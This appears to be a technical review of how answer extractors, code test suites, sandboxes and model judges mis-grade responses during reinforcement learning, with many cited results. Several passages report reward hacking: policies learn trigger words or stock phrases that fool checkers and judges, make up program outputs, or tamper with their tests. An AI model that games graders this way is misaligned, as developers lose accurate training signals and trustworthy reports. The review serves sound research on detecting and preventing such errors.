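A strict extractor is easier to justify in training than in evaluation because a model that loses reward for a missing box can learn to write one, after which the rule does little harm. A lenient extractor gives the model more ways to be marked correct by accident. If the code took any letter in the text as the answer, a response that began "Option A looks tempting" could earn credit for A. If it accepted a match anywhere, the model could maximize its reward by listing all the options.

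Strict answer extraction is most misleading when comparing a model before and after training, because only the trained model has practised the format. Lyu suggests reporting how often the extractor finds any answer in the untrained model's responses, and rescoring the stored responses with a second extractor. Neither requires another training run. If the extraction rate is low before training, the gain may come mostly from learning the format.

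### Rules or models

A language model can recognize that 45° answers a question about an angle, which no reasonable set of string rules will do. The usual design is a hybrid in which the model checks only the answers that the rules reject. With the best model that Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested, this raised recall on Skywork-OR1 from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowered precision only from 0.99 to 0.98. The checker from *TinyV*, which has 1.5 billion parameters, works the same way and adds about 6% overhead to training.

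The harm this design does depends on how often the policy is right, so a single precision figure is not enough to judge it. Suppose the rules reject 10% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones, and the model then checks the rejected answers, accepting nine-tenths of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, the hybrid rewards 896 responses, of which 5 are wrong. If only 100 are correct, it rewards 144, of which 45 are wrong. A checker that is nearly harmless late in training could therefore mislead a weak policy on hard problems. Some models also accept far more than 5% of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the language model checker in the study by Cai and colleagues accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

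Some wrong answers are also much more likely to pass than others. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave model-based checkers deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted meaningless symbols, such as a lone opening brace, 44.4% of the time. The checker behind the 0.98 recall accepted 22.1% of answers that began with a claim to be correct. A rule-based first stage doesn't prevent this, because it passes every answer it rejects to the model.

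The exception was xVerify, a family of checkers that give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the bad answers in each of the six main categories, although it recovered fewer correct answers than the checker with the best recall. Huang, Zeng and colleagues recommend using rules alone where the rules have high recall, and combining them with this kind of checker elsewhere. That seems right for mathematics, but it makes sense to fix the whitespace first, because the model never has to judge a correct answer that the rules accept.

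## Test suites as graders of code

Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but graders for code both accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. They run the program on a set of tests, so it doesn't matter how the model wrote the solution. However, no practical set of tests covers every input, and the verdict also depends on the machine that runs the tests.

### From a response to a reward

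The grader extracts the code from the response and builds the program, along with any libraries it needs. It then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. Finally, it compares each output with the expected one and combines the results into a reward. Each step can fail in either direction:

| Step | A correct program scores 0 | A wrong program scores 1 |
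|---|---|---|
| extract | the grader takes the last code block, which only shows how to call the function | the response offers several programs and the grader accepts any that passes |
| build | the sandbox lacks a library | the sandbox still holds an earlier, correct program |
| run | a busy machine exceeds the time limit | the grader reads a crash as a success |
| compare | the test expects one order when any order is right | the comparison ignores order when order matters |
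| combine | one defective test fails | the grader skips the test that would have failed |

A coding agent edits an existing project over many steps and produces a patch (a set of changes to the project's files). *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon grades patches during training. The trainer extracts the patch, applies it in a separate sandbox and runs the project's tests there. Grading separately is a precaution, because policies sometimes learn to tamper with their tests instead of solving the task.

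### Errors from the sandbox

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task has a reference patch, the change that the project's developers made. Yan and colleagues found that 15 of the 500 reference patches got different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outbound network traffic. A policy that reproduced one of these patches could earn a reward of 1 or 0 depending on the sandbox settings.

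*LEGO-RL* (2026) removes the need for network access by packaging the tests' dependencies with each task. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) leaves out some tests and some entire tasks because of environment problems, including network limits. Leaving out a test keeps it from rejecting correct patches, but a patch that fails only that test then earns full reward.

Whether a correct program passes a time limit can depend on how busy the machine is. A program that takes 4 seconds on an idle machine takes 12 if other jobs slow it to a third of its speed, so it fails a 10-second limit. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), nearly full disks slowed the sandboxes so much that timeouts invalidated 6–7% of all rollouts until the developers fixed the problem.

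A generous time limit makes pass rates less sensitive to the system that runs the programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) graded the same programs with two execution systems. The pass rates were close at a limit of 10 seconds. At 0.1 seconds, one system passed many more programs because it measured shorter running times for them.

The code also needs a rule for sandbox failures. Amazon's trainer retries failures that it identifies as infrastructure faults, and samples a new response if the retries produce no verdict. *Code-A1* (2026) makes up to five attempts and then assigns a reward of 0. This is harmless only if the sandbox fails for the whole group, so that every response has the same reward and an advantage of zero. *Code-A1* argues that responses in the same group do share the same reward, but if all eight are correct and the sandbox fails for one, GRPO gives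 that response an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38.

Amazon's software also had the opposite fault. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit status, which shows whether it succeeded. In an earlier build, the sandbox could report a failed command as successful if the message containing this number arrived in two pieces. Amazon used that build in 122 training runs, and its records don't show how often the error occurred.

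Yan and colleagues now check before training that each task's reference patch passes the tests and that an empty patch fails. On two SWE-bench Verified tasks the empty patch passed, so a policy could have earned full reward by changing nothing. The check takes little compute, but it tries only one correct patch and one wrong one, so it can't show whether the tests would grade other patches correctly.

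### A wrong program that passes three tests

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. One task asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a solution from ChatGPT that sorts the elements correctly but converts them to a set in its last line. A Python set does not preserve sorted order, yet the program passes three of the original tests:

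| Test | First list | Second list | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
| original | 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| original | 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| added | 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The standard version of Python orders whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in order, but 8 comes first because its remainder is 0.

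Suppose a GRPO group has two correct programs, two with this mistake and four that crash. With only the three original tests, four programs pass and each gets an advantage of +1, so training encourages the mistake as strongly as the correct solution. With the added test, the correct programs get +1.73 and the mistaken ones −0.58.

Liu and colleagues extended HumanEval from an average of 9.6 tests per task to 764. They asked ChatGPT for difficult inputs and then altered these automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Across 26 models, the relative drop was up to 19.3% in the share of programs that passed and up to 28.9% in the chance that at least one of 100 attempts passed. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%.

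Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total. One rejected 31 December as an invalid date. If expected outputs came from a defective solution, adding tests would cause more correct programs to be rejected, so the team rewrote all the reference solutions.

### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when a model trains with only a few tests per task, which the HumanEval results don't show. The study used MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, which has about three tests per task. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones.

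Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 tasks in two sets of runs, one using the original tests for the reward and the other using only the extra tests. Everything else was the same, with five seeds per set and 400 steps per run. Zhang used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 tasks that were not in the training data, including all of HumanEval.

The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on the held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.74). On the training tasks, 50.0% of responses in the runs with the original tests passed both suites, and another 8.8% passed only the original one. In the other runs, 50.4% passed the extra tests. The policies were about equally good, and the higher reward came almost entirely from responses that passed only the original tests.

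Zhang examined all 2,821 training responses that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Others failed because an extra test rejected correct code, used an input the task didn't allow, assumed an unstated convention or hit a resource limit. These responses were produced during training, whereas the 15.3% figure comes from the untrained model.

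The errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks. On the 77 training tasks where samples taken before training had revealed leaks, 45.9% of rewarded responses failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false acceptances. Developers can therefore find most of the tests worth repairing without a training run.

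The small held-out difference is weaker evidence that thin tests are harmless. Training raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points in either set of runs, which left little room for a difference to appear. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 points, but that is more than half of the largest gain. The result suggests that any damage is probably limited in short runs with small models, but it provides little evidence about larger models or longer programs.

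### Tests that demand too much

Tests from real projects often have the opposite fault, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A patch for a SWE-bench Verified task must pass the tests for that change without breaking existing behaviour. The model receives only the problem description and the unmodified project.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

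- **Tests that enforce an unstated detail (35.5%).** In a task from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error.
- **Tests that check unrequested behaviour (18.8%).** In a task from the project SymPy, the developers' change fixed three problems, and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.
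- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks selected because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside that selection.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable. OpenAI's counts may be higher partly because they include tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes. These made up 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review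 and 9.4% according to the engineers.

Thin tests may be more common than that in such benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that searched for wrong patches that pass the tests and found at least one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled. This shows how many test suites have a gap, but not how often an ordinary wrong patch passes.

These faults matter for training as well as evaluation, since Amazon's 122 runs trained on SWE-bench Verified. If no response passes an over-strict test, the GRPO group has no gradient and the task is wasted. It is worse if one response happens to use the required name, because training then rewards a guess or a memory of the project. OpenAI describes a task whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. The check with a reference patch and an empty patch can't find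 such tests, because the reference patch always uses the right name.

Using a language model to write more tests can reduce the number of incorrect solutions accepted but cause correct ones to be rejected. In the same audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Running the new tests on the reference patch would expose these defects, but it would miss a test that accepts the reference patch and rejects other correct solutions.

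### All-or-nothing or partial credit

The last step combines the test results into one number. Let s_k be 1 if the program passes test k and 0 otherwise. With K tests, the two usual rewards are

$$R_{\text{all}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every } s_k = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{part}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k$$

Partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards are both legitimate choices. The argument for partial credit is that when no response to a hard problem passes every test, an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

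Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards with all other settings fixed. They used GRPO and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts, averaged over two benchmarks:

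| Model and algorithm | All-or-nothing, 1 | Partial, 1 | All-or-nothing, 16 | Partial, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With the first model, partial credit sped up early learning under GRPO, but the benefit disappeared by the end of training. With 16 attempts, partial credit scored lower in all four comparisons. Neither giving harder tests more weight nor switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training consistently improved results.

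Li and colleagues argue that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Suppose the task is to check whether a number is prime, and eight of the ten tests use numbers that aren't. A program that always answers "False" scores 0.8, while one that identifies primes correctly but prints "no" instead of "False" scores only 0.2, even though it needs only a trivial fix. They also found that the updates from different partly correct programs tend to point in different directions and cancel out.

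Partial credit reduces the effect of defective tests on the reward, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this protection, as it does with other graded rewards. If a suite has 100 tests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing a correct program, an all-or-nothing reward rejects 9.5% of correct programs, while partial credit usually lowers the reward of those programs by only 0.01. But if 15 of 16 responses score 1 and the other scores 0.99, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had failed every test.

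## What grading errors do to training

Graders reject some correct responses and accept some wrong ones, but models trained with them often still improve. A short calculation shows why training can tolerate a high rate of random errors. Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage, even if they are rare when training starts.

### How errors shrink the reward gap

Let a be the grader's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. On average, a correct response earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

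$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, correct responses earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.6. A perfect grader has a J of 1.

If a share p of the responses is correct, subtracting the mean reward leaves an expected advantage of (1 − p)J for a correct response and −pJ for a wrong one. Grading errors therefore scale both advantages by J. At J = 0.6, training still moves in the right direction, but the signal is 60% as strong. At J = 0, correct and wrong responses receive the same reward on average, so the model can't learn from it which responses are correct. When J is negative, wrong responses receive more reward on average, so training makes the model worse.

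Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the verdicts of the tests. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were:

| False positive rate a | False negative rate b | J | Problems solved |
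|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The expected gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is then

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where q is the share of all responses that earn a reward of 1. Take a question that the model solves 12.8% of the time. With a perfect grader, the gap is 2.99. With b = 0.7, only 3.8% of responses earn a reward, the standard deviation is small, and the gap is 1.56. With a = 0.7, 74% of responses earn a reward and the gap is only 0.68. False positives therefore do more damage on questions the model usually fails, and by symmetry false negatives do more damage on questions it usually solves.

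Rad and colleagues instead connect this difference to their formula for late training. But that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened.

They also argue that, as long as J is positive, random errors change only how fast the model learns, so it eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. Their runs were too short to test this. Their analysis shows that the claim fails when the objective includes a KL penalty, because the errors shrink the reward gap but not the penalty. In the earlier example of left and right with β = 1, a J of 0.6 lowers the optimal probability of right from 0.731 to 0.646, however long training lasts.

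### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on other features of the question or the response, such as its format or a particular word. The policy controls its own wording, so it can learn to trigger such an error or to avoid it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

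Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program generated the problems and knew the answers, the researchers could add errors to the checker used for training and still measure true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, sampling four responses per question. The models started at 20.6% and 16.2%. On 500 new problems, their accuracy after training was:

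| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the key | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

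J calculated from the error rates at the start of training can't predict this ranking. It was 0.5 in the two rows with random errors. In the "python" runs it started close to 1, because few responses contained the word "python" at first, but those runs ended with almost no correct answers.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned different behaviors along with them. A model that learned to say "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did the arithmetic as usual. With "python", the model wrote code that never ran and then made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −033.054 instead of 79.637.

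Once every response contains the trigger word, they all earn a reward of 1, so the group provides no gradient. The false positive rate is then 1 and J is 0. When the trigger word was "Certainly", the model stopped learning at whatever skill level it had reached by then, but when it was "python", the model had already unlearned the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues then used dozens of three-token phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. The result depended on how often the untrained model used the phrase and on whether responses containing it were better or worse than average:

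| Phrase | Initial frequency | Responses containing it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | better than average | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | better than average | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | worse than average | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | worse than average | 2% |

The phrase "reason step by" came from the prompt, and the model trained with it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. The phrase "Let me verify" did little harm because the model learned to solve the problems without it.

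Accepting fewer wrong answers can also make the outcome worse. Accuracy ended lower when the checker accepted near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, than when it accepted them on both sides. The one-sided rule probably trained the models to overestimate or underestimate. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.0001, where it still leveled off below the run with a correct checker. The audited mathematics checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 also used a tolerance of 0.0001.

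When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost normally. Such an answer received an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer always received 1. When the checker accepted these wrong answers every time, they received the same reward as correct ones.

These errors were artificial, but similar failures occur with unaltered graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language model judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. By contrast, the leaky Python tests that Zhang studied raised the training reward but barely changed held-out accuracy.

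### A checker that rejected English

False negatives are less dangerous because the policy gains nothing by triggering them. In one extreme case, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject every response that a language detector classified as English. The false negative rate was close to 1 at first, so J was close to 0. If those rejections had been random, the models would have learned very slowly.

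The false negative rate soon fell as Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the detector misclassify its responses, so its false negative rate fell too. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but later than they would have with a correct checker.

A model can avoid the error only if the checker accepts some correct response. When the checker can't parse the answer key, it accepts no correct response.

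### Flipped rewards

Other studies flip rewards at random, so that correct responses earn 0 and wrong ones earn 1. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. J averaged only 0.2 in that run. With half the questions flipped, where J is 0, the model did not learn.

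In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, even though J averaged 0.4. A positive J therefore does not guarantee progress, and a tolerance measured on one model may not apply to another.

Flipping individual responses can be worse than flipping whole groups. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This could be because GRPO compares responses within a group. If all eight responses to a question are correct, flipping the whole group gives eight equal rewards and no gradient. But if each response has a 10% chance of being flipped, 57% of such groups contain at least one flipped response. Training then discourages a correct response, as in the earlier example of a sandbox failure.

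### Wrong answer keys

A wrong key is a systematic error, because it affects every response to one question and favors a particular wrong answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied keys taken from a model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported that training on such keys lowered MATH-500 scores by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong keys included many correct ones, the 16.4% mentioned earlier, and removed them, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

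They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. Accuracy was lower than with correct keys by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. The drop in accuracy grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points on average at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

If every answer key is wrong, a correct answer never earns a reward and a wrong answer sometimes does, so J is slightly negative. The J model predicts that training will collapse, but the language model trained on these keys solved more problems in one attempt than the untrained one. It did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a model rewarded just for putting any answer in a box, so most of the gain may have come from learning the format. Given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

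Replacing the keys with random whole numbers was much more harmful. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model.

### Why random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math

Random rewards, unlike random keys, don't depend on the response, so J is 0 and training should not help. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's improvement disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model.

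Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** PPO's clip lets a likely token gain more probability than an unlikely one, so even random updates could strengthen existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles code, and using this style more often may help it solve problems.
- **Memorized test problems.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvements.
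- **A strong starting model.** A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful signal. It reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family as well, and attributes them to the strength of the model.

The second explanation best fits the disappearance of the gain on AIME 2025, but it doesn't explain how random updates would lead a model to use memorized answers more often, so another mechanism, perhaps clipping, must also contribute. The third conflicts with the weak results for Llama and OLMo2 unless those models were not strong enough. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

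The dispute affects other research on grading errors because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. A gain on MATH-500 with a faulty grader is weak evidence that the grader is good enough, unless the study also includes a run with random rewards. The experiments on decimal sums avoid memorized test questions because a program generated new ones.

### A second check for rejected answers

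*TinyV* tested a small model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based checker. The test used the checker's natural false negatives rather than injected errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the second check raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same checker. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows results with a gradient correction, described below, that uses TinyV only to estimate the false negative rate.

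| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Rules and TinyV | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |

The second check helped only the model with the highest initial accuracy. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a hybrid checker did more harm to a weaker policy. But four models are too few to confirm the pattern, and the differences are under 2 points.

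### Correcting the gradient

If a developer knows both error rates, the rewards can be corrected on average. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.17. A correct response then earns 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.

The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalization cancels it if the code applies the correction first. The updates are then the same as with no correction, although the logged rewards differ. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of GRPO's normalized advantages.

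Their forward correction needs only the false negative rate, b. It gives accepted responses a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1 (0.3 and −0.7 in the example), which equals the original reward minus a constant, 1 − b. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient, so with random errors this method has the same expected gradient as training on the uncorrected rewards without normalization. Its advantage over GRPO probably comes from the size and noise of the updates, or from leaving out the normalization. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

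Cai and colleagues first tested the backward and forward corrections on randomly injected errors, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Both came close to the results of training with correct rewards. They then set the false positive rate to 20% and the false negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

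The decline without correction is surprising because J was at least 0.35 for every format. Something in the training setup may have made GRPO unusually sensitive to grading errors. If so, the experiment exaggerates the value of the correction. On natural false negatives, the forward correction beat the rules alone by only 1.4 to 2.4 points (last column of the table).

The forward correction did not help with wrong keys. Zhu and Kang made half the keys wrong and compared the correction with four other modified versions of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO. All five performed about as well as plain GRPO, and more than 3 points below GRPO with correct keys on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that giving the forward correction the true error rates did not help either. An average rate can't show which questions have wrong keys, or which wrong answers those keys reward.

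### Repairing keys and graders

Rechecking the answer keys does help when the keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang tested this on human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. One researcher proposed corrections and another verified them. Of 600 examples, 372 needed correcting. Five base models had 5% to 12% lower accuracy when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

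Exploitable false positives need a different remedy. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty checker with a correct one on some training steps. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to restore learning. With the trigger "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the correct checker on every second step. In most cases the models kept writing the trigger but learned to give the correct answer as well. Because the faulty checker then accepted every response, it had no further effect, and the models learned only from the correct checker.

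Developers can also retrain a language model judge on the strings that fool it. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time.
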